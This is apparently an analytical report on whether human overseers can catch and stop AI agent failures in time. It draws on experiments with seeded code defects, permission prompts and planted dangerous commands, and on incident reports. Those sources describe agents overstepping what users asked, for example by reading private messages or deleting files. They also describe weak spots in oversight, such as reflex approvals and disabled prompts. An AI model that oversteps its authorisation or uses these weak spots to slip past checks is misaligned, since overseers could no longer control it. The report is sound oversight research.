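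This result is hard to fit to the first step of the oversight chain. The defective code was on screen the whole time, so in one sense the signal had reached everybody. But with a silent defect, the overseer usually has to produce the useful signal by thinking of something that might be wrong and testing it. If training made everyone read their evidence correctly and fix what they found, the number of defects fixed would rise from 28 to 37, or 52% of cases. If everyone instead tested the relevant requirements, and did as well at the later stages as the people who actually tested them, about 65% would be fixed. The 65% is probably optimistic, since people who chose poor tests may also have been worse at interpreting good ones.

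Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. For a reviewer applying the substitution test, these results suggest asking whether colleagues had similar skill in the work itself, rather than similar experience with agents.

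The kind of defect mattered even more. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed an error in a timetable function, which merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". With 12 people per task, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, but these two do not overlap (43% to 95% and 0% to 38%). On each of the other four tasks, between 25% and 50% of people fixed the error. The researchers' pilot study had not suggested such large differences.

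The database company's estimate could be badly wrong if it ignored this. With the other factors unchanged, a recognition rate of 0.75 would give a 0.49 probability of a timely stop, while a rate of 0.08 would give 0.05. The average of 39% applies only to the six defects that these researchers happened to choose.

### Practice, warnings and suspicion

After their first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51%) in the second round, up from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. About nine in ten did some extra checking in each round, but the quality of the checking improved. Relevant checking rose from 50% to 63% of cases, and when participants produced evidence of a defect, they recognised the defect in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15.

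Practice and luck with the tasks could explain part of the rise from 28% in the first round to 51% after feedback. The feedback may also have made participants suspicious. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that failing a task after feeling sure of it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". People at work don't usually suspect a trap, and they may never learn which errors they let through, so the 28% seems a better guide to an ordinary working day than the 51%.

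When the automatic check failed and a comment explained why, participants readily identified the problem. It is less clear how this visible failure affected their later vigilance. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after it, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this difference is real, a single correct task is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure. But the second group had only six people, and two more fixes would have raised their rate from 9% to 27%. The tasks also differed between the groups, although the gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty. Over the whole experiment, people fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues reasonably call the finding suggestive.

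### Confidence is a poor guide

After an incident, an overseer will often say that they checked the work and it looked fine. Investigators have little reason to treat even a sincere statement like this as evidence of a good check, because participants in the experiments were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. In the first round, their average confidence that the code met every requirement was 4.30 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. Seeing their results hardly changed this, with averages of 4.22 and 3.94 in the second round. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases, or 79%. (The match with the 34 cases lost before any evidence existed is a coincidence.)

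Time distinguishes the two groups better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the defect once it was found, so the difference doesn't show that a slower check would have caught the missed defects. The pattern also reverses when tasks are compared. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable function, where nearly everyone failed, and 6.1 minutes on billing, where most succeeded.

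The participants also wore smart glasses and a watch, but the researchers found no reliable marker of attention in their gaze, pulse or breathing. People who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who didn't), presumably because they were reading or thinking. The rate of typing made no difference, so by counting keystrokes an employer would learn very little about whether overseers were engaged. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and one said the opposite.

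A better display can make the problem of confidence worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, which lets a person follow and steer an agent as it works in a web browser. In the last study, participants judged eight finished answers to research questions, half of them wrong. For four answers, they had the usual record of the agent's steps and screenshots. For the other four, they also had a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence.

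Accuracy was 73% with the usual display and 77% with the new one. Judging by the breakdown of the results, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers (8%) with the usual display and none with the new one. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the usual one, but with 13 cases in each group this difference could be chance. Those who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

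One possible reason is that the new display relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. The researchers did this deliberately, because a real system would probably make the same mistake, and they suggest that the ticks may have encouraged false confidence. It is hard to blame an overseer for trusting such a tick, but a reviewer who later found it in the records could easily conclude that the overseer had all the information they needed.

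An earlier study in the same series compared several ways of summarising an agent's actions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, but each design was tested on different tasks, so the size of the gap means little. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. It did look reasonable, because the error was in how the agent carried out one of the steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that access to an agent's actions does not ensure effective oversight, and recommends grouping those actions by goal. Grouping them this way might well help, but a list of goals could hide a bad step just as a flowchart does, so someone should test it with real errors before relying on it.

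### When the agent has to ask first

All of these participants had to find an error in finished work. The job should be much easier if the agent describes each action in plain language and waits for permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including sorting email and getting to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's request, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

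One group had to approve or deny every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had selected in advance, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Rules set in advance |
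|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests for permission | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about one | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The first group had almost every advantage in the oversight chain. The signal reached them, the button worked, and the agent waited for as long as they needed. They still let through 40% of the actions that nobody had asked for. The second group was interrupted less often and spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with about eight in the first group, but blocked slightly less.

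The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they were 20 percentage points below the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They were also 14.5 points below the second group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They blocked less mostly because they chose the rule "ask" 114 times out of 140, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and their rules allowed the other 15 automatically. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

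Yan cannot explain why this group approved so much more often when asked. Its members saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back to them, so comparing approval rates is not fair. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, because it was too small. Without the added people, the overall result was much the same, with a gap of 25 points between this group and the first.

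A more basic objection is that some of these actions may not have been failures. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and about 90% of those who were asked about it approved. They may have thought the call was a good idea, and an overseer who allows something useful has not failed. Only about a third approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Such a study needs an independent standard for what counts as a failure, but that standard depends partly on the user's wishes, which here could be quite different from the researcher's.

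But changing preferences don't account for everything. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle particular actions. The assistant later asked the rule writers to approve 56 actions that they hadn't requested and had said it should never take. They approved 24. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but it seems unlikely that this explains all 24 approvals. People in all three groups reported feeling well in control.

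Experiments can also give the overseer credit that belongs to the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as consent boxes ticked by default. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, completing eight others. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording run, or object by skipping the task.

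Participants avoided manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on four, and less often on two. The paper reports improvement on 14, which seems to include the ties. For the pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. These gains are weaker evidence for human oversight than they appear, because in earlier tests without overseers, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervised runs did worst on those same five, with avoidance rates of 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%. They scored above 90% on the other 11, probably in large part because Operator avoided those manipulations itself.

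Measuring preventability requires comparing an agent that has an overseer with the same agent without one. Comparing people who oversee an agent with people who work alone doesn't measure this. In the worst case, a page that made registration seem compulsory, people avoided the manipulation 40% of the time when working alone and 25% of the time when overseeing an agent. With about 11 participants for each design and condition, that difference may be noise, but it isn't evidence that overseeing helped.

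The participants also noticed less when they were watching the agent, reporting no awareness of a manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." In many of their successful interventions, they stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, rather than because they spotted the manipulation.

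An overseer who stops an agent whenever something looks odd can prevent harm without identifying the problem, and deserves credit for doing so. But this overseer may also stop a lot of harmless work. Tang and colleagues could not measure these false alarms because every website in their study contained a manipulation.

### Noticing a problem and putting it right

Noticing a problem may not be enough to solve it, but most experiments combine noticing and solving in a single score. The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows that people can do the first without the second. Its 12 participants each ran three tasks at once on a live system. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and made an estimate.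 Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer.

The scale is tiny, and the task was harder than it sounds because the aquarium charged different prices on different days. An investigator who read only the logs from those three sessions would find that the person had seen the problem, had full control of the browser, and had failed to prevent the error. It would be unfair to conclude, as the investigator naturally might, that the person should have acted on it, because they saw the problem and still could not get the right result. In the coding experiment, where participants worked on one short function at a time, most people who recognised a defect managed to fix it.

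Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, measured separately how often people encountered problematic actions and whether they could correct them once they were visible. In the study, 48 people used agents on the live web under four arrangements, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The arrangement affected the first measure more reliably than the second. Arrangements built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong improvement in stopping those that still occurred. According to the participants' accounts, having the controls was not enough, because intervening depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

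Estimates of preventability based on incidents can therefore miss harm that oversight prevents by stopping failures from starting. In a hypothetical company, agents start 20 harmful actions in every 1,000 tasks, and overseers stop 30% of them, so 14 cause harm. The company then has overseers agree on a plan with the agent first. Harmful actions fall to 10 per 1,000 tasks, overseers still stop 30%, and seven cause harm. The added oversight has halved the harm, but a reviewer who looks only at failures in progress would still find that overseers stop 30%. The calculation in the previous section also misses this effect, because it begins when a failure has already produced a signal.

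### Response against a clock

None of these experiments had a point after which it was too late to act. Yan's assistant waited for an answer. The five-minute timer in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study only turned red, and participants could carry on. The experiments can therefore help to estimate the recognition rate, but they provide very little evidence about the chance that a person would respond in time. Tests of automated monitors against agents that try to hide their conduct do not help to estimate that chance, because a monitor's detection score is not evidence that a person would have stopped the act in time.

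Researchers have timed people against deadlines much more often in automated driving. In a typical experiment, someone sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, perhaps using a phone or watching a video. Then a warning sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the driver takes to take over by steering or braking. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 such studies by Zhang and colleagues found that average takeover times were generally a few seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment.

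The spread matters as much as the average here too, and Zhang and colleagues found a close link between the two, with larger standard deviations in conditions with longer average times. A log-normal distribution produces this pattern if the log standard deviation stays the same. If that value is 0.4 and the median is three seconds, the slowest 5% of drivers need at least 5.8 seconds. A distraction that doubles the median to six seconds raises that threshold to 11.6 seconds, an increase of almost six seconds compared with three for the typical driver.

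Two of the findings also complicate preventability calculations for AI agents. First, if people respond faster when a situation is urgent, the time required depends on the time available, and an analyst who treats them as independent will get the wrong answer. An engineer who knew that the backup was about to run would presumably hurry, but the engineer in the database case may not have known about the deadline. Second, people benefit from previous takeovers, and an average over repeated trials includes people who have just had practice. In a real incident, the overseer may be facing this kind of failure for the first time.

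Drivers' reaction times, which are measured in seconds, do not carry over to people overseeing agents. A driver can brake first and work out what happened afterwards, and braking is often the right thing to do, but an overseer who has to understand an agent's work before deciding needs far longer. Participants took nearly four minutes on average to judge a single answer from Magentic-UI, and those who dealt with a silent defect in the coding experiment took almost 11 minutes per task. A company could let its overseers respond more like drivers by giving them a pause button that does no damage and telling them to use it whenever they are unsure. Their response time would then depend mostly on how quickly they noticed something odd, and they could work out what had happened after the agent stopped.

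### What laboratory failures leave out

The rate of failure in these experiments bears no resemblance to ordinary work.

| Experiment | Cases with a failure or manipulation | What the overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 4 of 6 tasks | Fix the code before handing it over |
| Simulated assistant | 7 of 18 actions | Deny an action before it ran |
| Answers to research questions, last study | 4 of 8 answers | Judge an answer after the agent had finished |
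| Manipulative websites | All 16 tasks | Skip the rest of a recording |

Failures are far rarer in real use than in these experiments, and people who approve one harmless action after another form habits that a one-hour session cannot reproduce, so the laboratory rates are probably too high. Researchers make failures common for a practical reason. If one task in 100 had contained a silent defect, the coding experiment would have needed 7,100 tasks to collect its 71 cases. At about eight minutes each, those tasks would have taken more than 900 hours, mostly spent observing people as they rightly accepted correct code.

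The low stakes have the opposite effect, since nobody in these experiments could lose money, data or a job by missing an error. A participant in the coding study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more carefully in a serious case. Yan's participants received $10 for about 11 minutes and were protecting a fictional person's bank records. Someone guarding their employer's customer database might take much more care, at least for the first few weeks. There is no good way to tell which of the two effects is larger, so we can't treat 39% as a lower or upper bound for real overseers.

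The missing deadline is a more serious problem for measuring preventability. In the coding experiment, a defect fixed after 20 minutes counted as much as one fixed after two. That is reasonable for unreleased code, but if the same code had been changing live records and the damage had become permanent after five minutes, many of the 28 successes would have come too late. The Operator recordings have a related weakness, because participants could object to what they saw without having to take over the browser and repair anything.

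The agents in these studies are also dated. Tang and colleagues used a 2025 version of Operator, and the last study of Magentic-UI used GPT-5. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Researchers who seed errors can partly avoid this problem because they choose the errors, but they can easily choose ones that current agents no longer make. The coding tasks involved single functions, while real overseers often have to review changes across a large program.

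*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) usefully distinguishes between a control that is documented, one that somebody observes in action, and one that changes the outcome. It proposes experiments that vary when an agent pauses for approval and what it shows the person, and then measure understanding, error detection, the quality of approvals, fatigue and the cost of interruptions. The database company could cheaply add a deadline to such an experiment. The company would need a copy of the database, an agent set up to delete the wrong records, a backup job that really runs after 30 minutes, and an engineer at home with the usual phone and permissions. The score would be the number of customer records left at the end.

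## Evidence from live use: planted tests, approval records and user reports

Employers can measure how people perform on an ordinary shift, when failures are rare, by planting a known failure in their real work without warning and recording how they respond. Many airports run such tests daily.

### Threat images in real baggage

Airport security officers use X-ray images to decide which bags need a search. With threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real bag. After deciding, the officer learns that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no feedback. The airport also gets a record of each officer's hits and misses on ordinary working days.

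The projected images also make threats less rare, which matters because rarity causes misses. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, later studies found that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, for example at 2% rather than 50%, and that their hit and false-alarm rates both fall. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide more quickly that it is clear.

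Researchers have disagreed about how much of this is a failure to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people in a fast, repetitive task often press "no" out of habit and realise their mistake at once. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then used images more like real baggage and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

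Both kinds of miss probably occur when people approve an agent's actions, and they need different remedies. A ten-second delay before an approved command runs would help someone who clicked too fast, but not someone who never looked at the part of the command that mattered.

The growing reluctance to report a target also makes a company's own records harder to interpret. An engineer whose false alarms decline over a year with few failures may have become better at the job or just less willing to call anything a failure.

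For the same reason, planting failures changes the behaviour the company wants to measure. In the earlier alarm-load example, an engineer received about 100 false alerts and 0.9 true ones per shift. One planted failure per shift would raise the share of alerts that deserve a response from about 0.9% to 1.9%. That is probably good for safety, and the measured hit rate also applies to real failures as long as the engineer can't tell them from planted ones. But a company that ran the tests for three months and then stopped could not assume that the hit rate would last.

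### Planted errors in an agent's work

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose a similar test for people who oversee agents. They would plant known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and treat a missed one as direct evidence that the overseer's judgement has declined. The employer could then offer a break, a change of task or retraining. The proposal follows from their main argument that long periods of overseeing automation wear down the attention and skill that overseeing requires.

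They report no results but point out two risks. This monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers could reuse the data to rate employees. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it.

A planted error must also be hard to recognise as a test. If engineers recognise a fifth of the planted failures as tests and stop all of them, but stop only 30% of the rest, the company will measure a hit rate of 44% when the true rate is 30%. It could reduce this overestimate by copying failures from its own incident files and by asking engineers after each test whether they had suspected it was a test. Estimating a hit rate to within about ten percentage points can take around 100 tests, or five weeks if 20 engineers each get one test a week.

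Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test along these lines, though not on people doing their own jobs. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%.

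Anthropic also put the commands through auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether to allow an action. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, presumably because some were harder to recognise than others. Having a tester check whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

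It is unclear how well the 13.6% applies to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. It does not report the testers' false-alarm rate, and their hit rate means little without it.

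The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the drop. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

The classifier's 89% also depends on the commands being plainly dangerous. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated checkers of three widely used coding agents on actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The checkers wrongly approved 54–93% of them. For 132 such actions, adding the missing rules about what the user had authorised cut the miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers had failed mostly because they lacked information about what the user wanted, which the user has. A test that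 plants only plainly dangerous commands therefore leaves out the failures that a human overseer is best placed to catch.

### Timing a stop

A command that a user denies never runs, so Anthropic's testers had no deadline to meet. In the database case, the deletions are already under way when the alert goes out. The company can measure how long a stop takes by running an unannounced drill on a copy of the system, with the permissions engineers have on a normal night.

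The drill has to keep recording after somebody halts the agent. In a hypothetical run, the engineer opens the alert after six minutes and halts the agent after 14. The last queued deletion finishes after 21 minutes, and the engineer cancels the backup after 24. A company that stopped timing at the halt command would think it had 16 of the 30 minutes to spare, when it had six. The training exercises that Mitchell and colleagues recommend are meant to preserve skill and scepticism, and would not reveal this problem.

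A few successful drills can't show that failures are rare. If engineers beat the deadline in all of ten drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 successes without a failure, it could still be almost 10%. Completion times are more informative than a count of passes. Ten successes that took between five and 28 minutes should worry the company more than ten that took between 12 and 18.

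Ordinary use can supply some of these times without a drill. When a user interrupts an agent, a log can record the action that went wrong, the time of the interruption and the agent's last action before it stopped. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A user therefore has less than a minute to notice a problem during a typical turn, and may be away from the desk during the longest ones.

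### What approval records can show

In the same Anthropic study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed, so they have not necessarily given up on oversight.

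That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users prevent more harm than new users, or even as much. Someone who denies a request in advance doesn't need to interrupt it later, so a switch from approving to watching would raise the interruption rate even if people stopped no more failures than before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. Those who trusted the agent least may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

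The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Claude sorted the interruptions into categories, so the shares are approximate.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) found similar reasons for intervening when 20 people completed 400 web tasks with an agent. Participants stepped in to correct errors, to enforce preferences they had not stated and to help with awkward web pages. Some occasionally took over to prevent a mistake they could not undo. One group rarely intervened at all, and another tended to take control late and keep it. Because participants differed this much, their average interruption rate is a poor predictor of what any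 one of them would do.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 article reports 97%. Many users may be approving by reflex, as Anthropic suggests, but careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

Suppose users receive 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and reject 2.9% of the harmless ones because they would rather do the job another way. If they catch every harmful request, they approve 97.0% of all requests. If they catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones, like the testers, they approve 97.1%. The approval rate differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point between perfect and very poor oversight.

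Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous command.

To judge accuracy, a company needs to know how many requests were harmful and which of those the users approved. Review times can help a little. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people spend longer on more complex actions. Somebody who approves a 40-line script in one second has not read it, but somebody who takes a minute may have read it closely or been doing something else.

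Finding harmful requests after users have approved them takes a lot of work. In the example above, auditors who checked 1,000 approved requests at random would find about one harmful request, even if users had missed most of the harmful ones. Planting a harmful request takes much less work, because the company already knows that users should reject it.

As a shortcut, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The sessions were from May and June 2026, in accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm occurred and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

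The comparison is more relevant than an approval rate, but it has two weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be smaller even if serious harm was just as common.

A session with manual approval may also contain harmful actions that no person saw. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. For most of them, the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. A reviewer who finds "manual approval" in the settings still has to establish that a prompt appeared.

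Anthropic has also collected 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions while employees were using it. The employee denied the action in some cases, and somebody flagged it afterwards in others. The number of each would give a rough estimate of how often employees stop such actions, but Anthropic reports only that the classifier missed 17% of the cases. The estimate would also leave out cases that nobody noticed.

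Ecologists estimate how many animals they missed by comparing two separate counts. A company could estimate how many agent failures it missed by comparing two separate checks in the same way. If the checks are independent, the number of failures that both missed is roughly the number found only by the first, times the number found only by the second, divided by the number found by both. If the checks tend to miss the same failures, this estimate is too low. Anthropic's test with paid testers shows the problem, because the true number is known. The formula gives 800 × 6 / 137, or about 35 commands missed by both the testers and the classifier, but the real number was 110.

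### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints describe real losses, often in more detail than a company's logs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports, mostly from GitHub, of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 described weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

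The user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. Six reports fall into both groups.

These failures happened at different steps of the oversight chain. Users who had turned off approval prompts received no signal. They could have left the prompts on, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, they would then have had to answer hundreds per session. A review that records only that the user disabled approval would leave out why so many users disable it.

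In the other group, the user received a signal, but it did not tell them enough. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine because developers often run scripts with that name, but approving it also authorises any malicious code hidden inside. An ideal overseer would read the script first, but a competent developer with a normal workload rarely would, so it would be harsh to conclude that the developer could have prevented the damage.

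Where the reports made clear when users became aware of the harm, 83% noticed immediately, but often too late to prevent serious damage. Of the cases where the outcome was known, 40% involved a permanent loss of at least some data, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Anthropic, by contrast, estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. The 40% and 0.8% figures are compatible because people post about disasters rather than ordinary edits they can easily undo.

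Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that gives users more time to prevent damage. It holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them, so deleted files aren't lost before then. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The extra time doesn't help users who commit everything without checking it.

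The reports cannot show how often oversight fails, so 105 out of 290 is not an estimate of the chance that an overseer will miss a failure. Suppose 1,000 users each receive a dangerous request, 900 deny it, and ten of the remaining 100 later post about the damage. Researchers who collect the posts will find those ten failures and none of the 900 cases in which oversight worked.

Users had skipped approval in 28% of the reports, and according to Anthropic's August article, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. These similar percentages do not show that switching off the checks adds hardly any risk, because the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that harmed nobody, and users may switch off the checks mainly where they have little to lose.

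### How developers decide what to approve

Surveys can cover the routine decisions that nobody complains about. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

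About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. Somebody who follows this rule would give the setup.py request little attention.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% said that they often approve at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code that their agents write and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Investigators should therefore not assume that a developer who reviews code carefully would also have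 studied a command before approving it.

Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more out of habit, so the gap doesn't mean that warnings make people careless. But it gives a company little reason to expect that circulating incident reports will be enough to make developers review actions closely.

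The developers also differed widely in how much freedom they gave their agents. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. This complicates the substitution test, because one colleague's answer is weak evidence when habits vary this much. Reviewers would do better to ask several colleagues.

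Both surveys used volunteers and relied on self-reports. Someone who believes they read every request carefully may still miss the part that matters, as many participants did in the laboratory. Only 20% of the developers in the study by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions, so many of the others might have little more than memory to rely on after an incident.

### Combining the measurements

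A permission prompt stops a dangerous command only if the prompt appears and the user denies the command. Usage records can show how often prompts appear, and planted tests can show how often users deny dangerous commands. If 25% of sessions run without prompts, and users deny 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked, the probability that a dangerous command is stopped is 0.75 × 0.136, or about 10%. With the testers' denial rates from early and late in a session, the probability is about 13% and 4%, respectively.

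This is only a rough estimate for manual approval, because one number comes from real users and the other from paid testers. The rules that suppress individual prompts would lower the probability. It might be higher for developers protecting their own work, who can also sometimes interrupt the agent or restore a file after approving a bad command.

The database company could collect all its data from its own engineers to avoid mixing different groups of people. For each planted failure, it would record whether the engineer received an alert, how long they looked at it, what they decided and how long the stop took to take effect. It would also need to plant harmless requests that look odd, because engineers worried about their scores might stop anything unusual.

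## Re-enacting accidents to see whether an operator could have avoided them

With drills and planted failures, a company can measure how well its engineers stop the kinds of failure it thought to test. After an accident, investigators have to ask about one particular failure, and the person who faced it can't face it again unprepared. Transport investigators get around this by re-enacting the event with somebody else, or a model of somebody else, in the operator's place. Their reports vary in detail, but the work has four main steps:

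1. Fix the timeline. Different recorders keep different clocks, so investigators have to line them up before they can tell what came first.
2. Establish what the operator could perceive at each moment. A recorder may hold information that never reached the operator. Before one of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, two sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees during the take-off roll, but no cockpit display showed the difference.
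3. Choose a standard of performance. Somebody has to decide how quickly and how well the stand-in will respond.
4. Re-run the event with the stand-in and change as little else as possible.

The first two steps are mostly matters of fact. The third is partly a choice, and it can reverse the answer.

### Flight 1549

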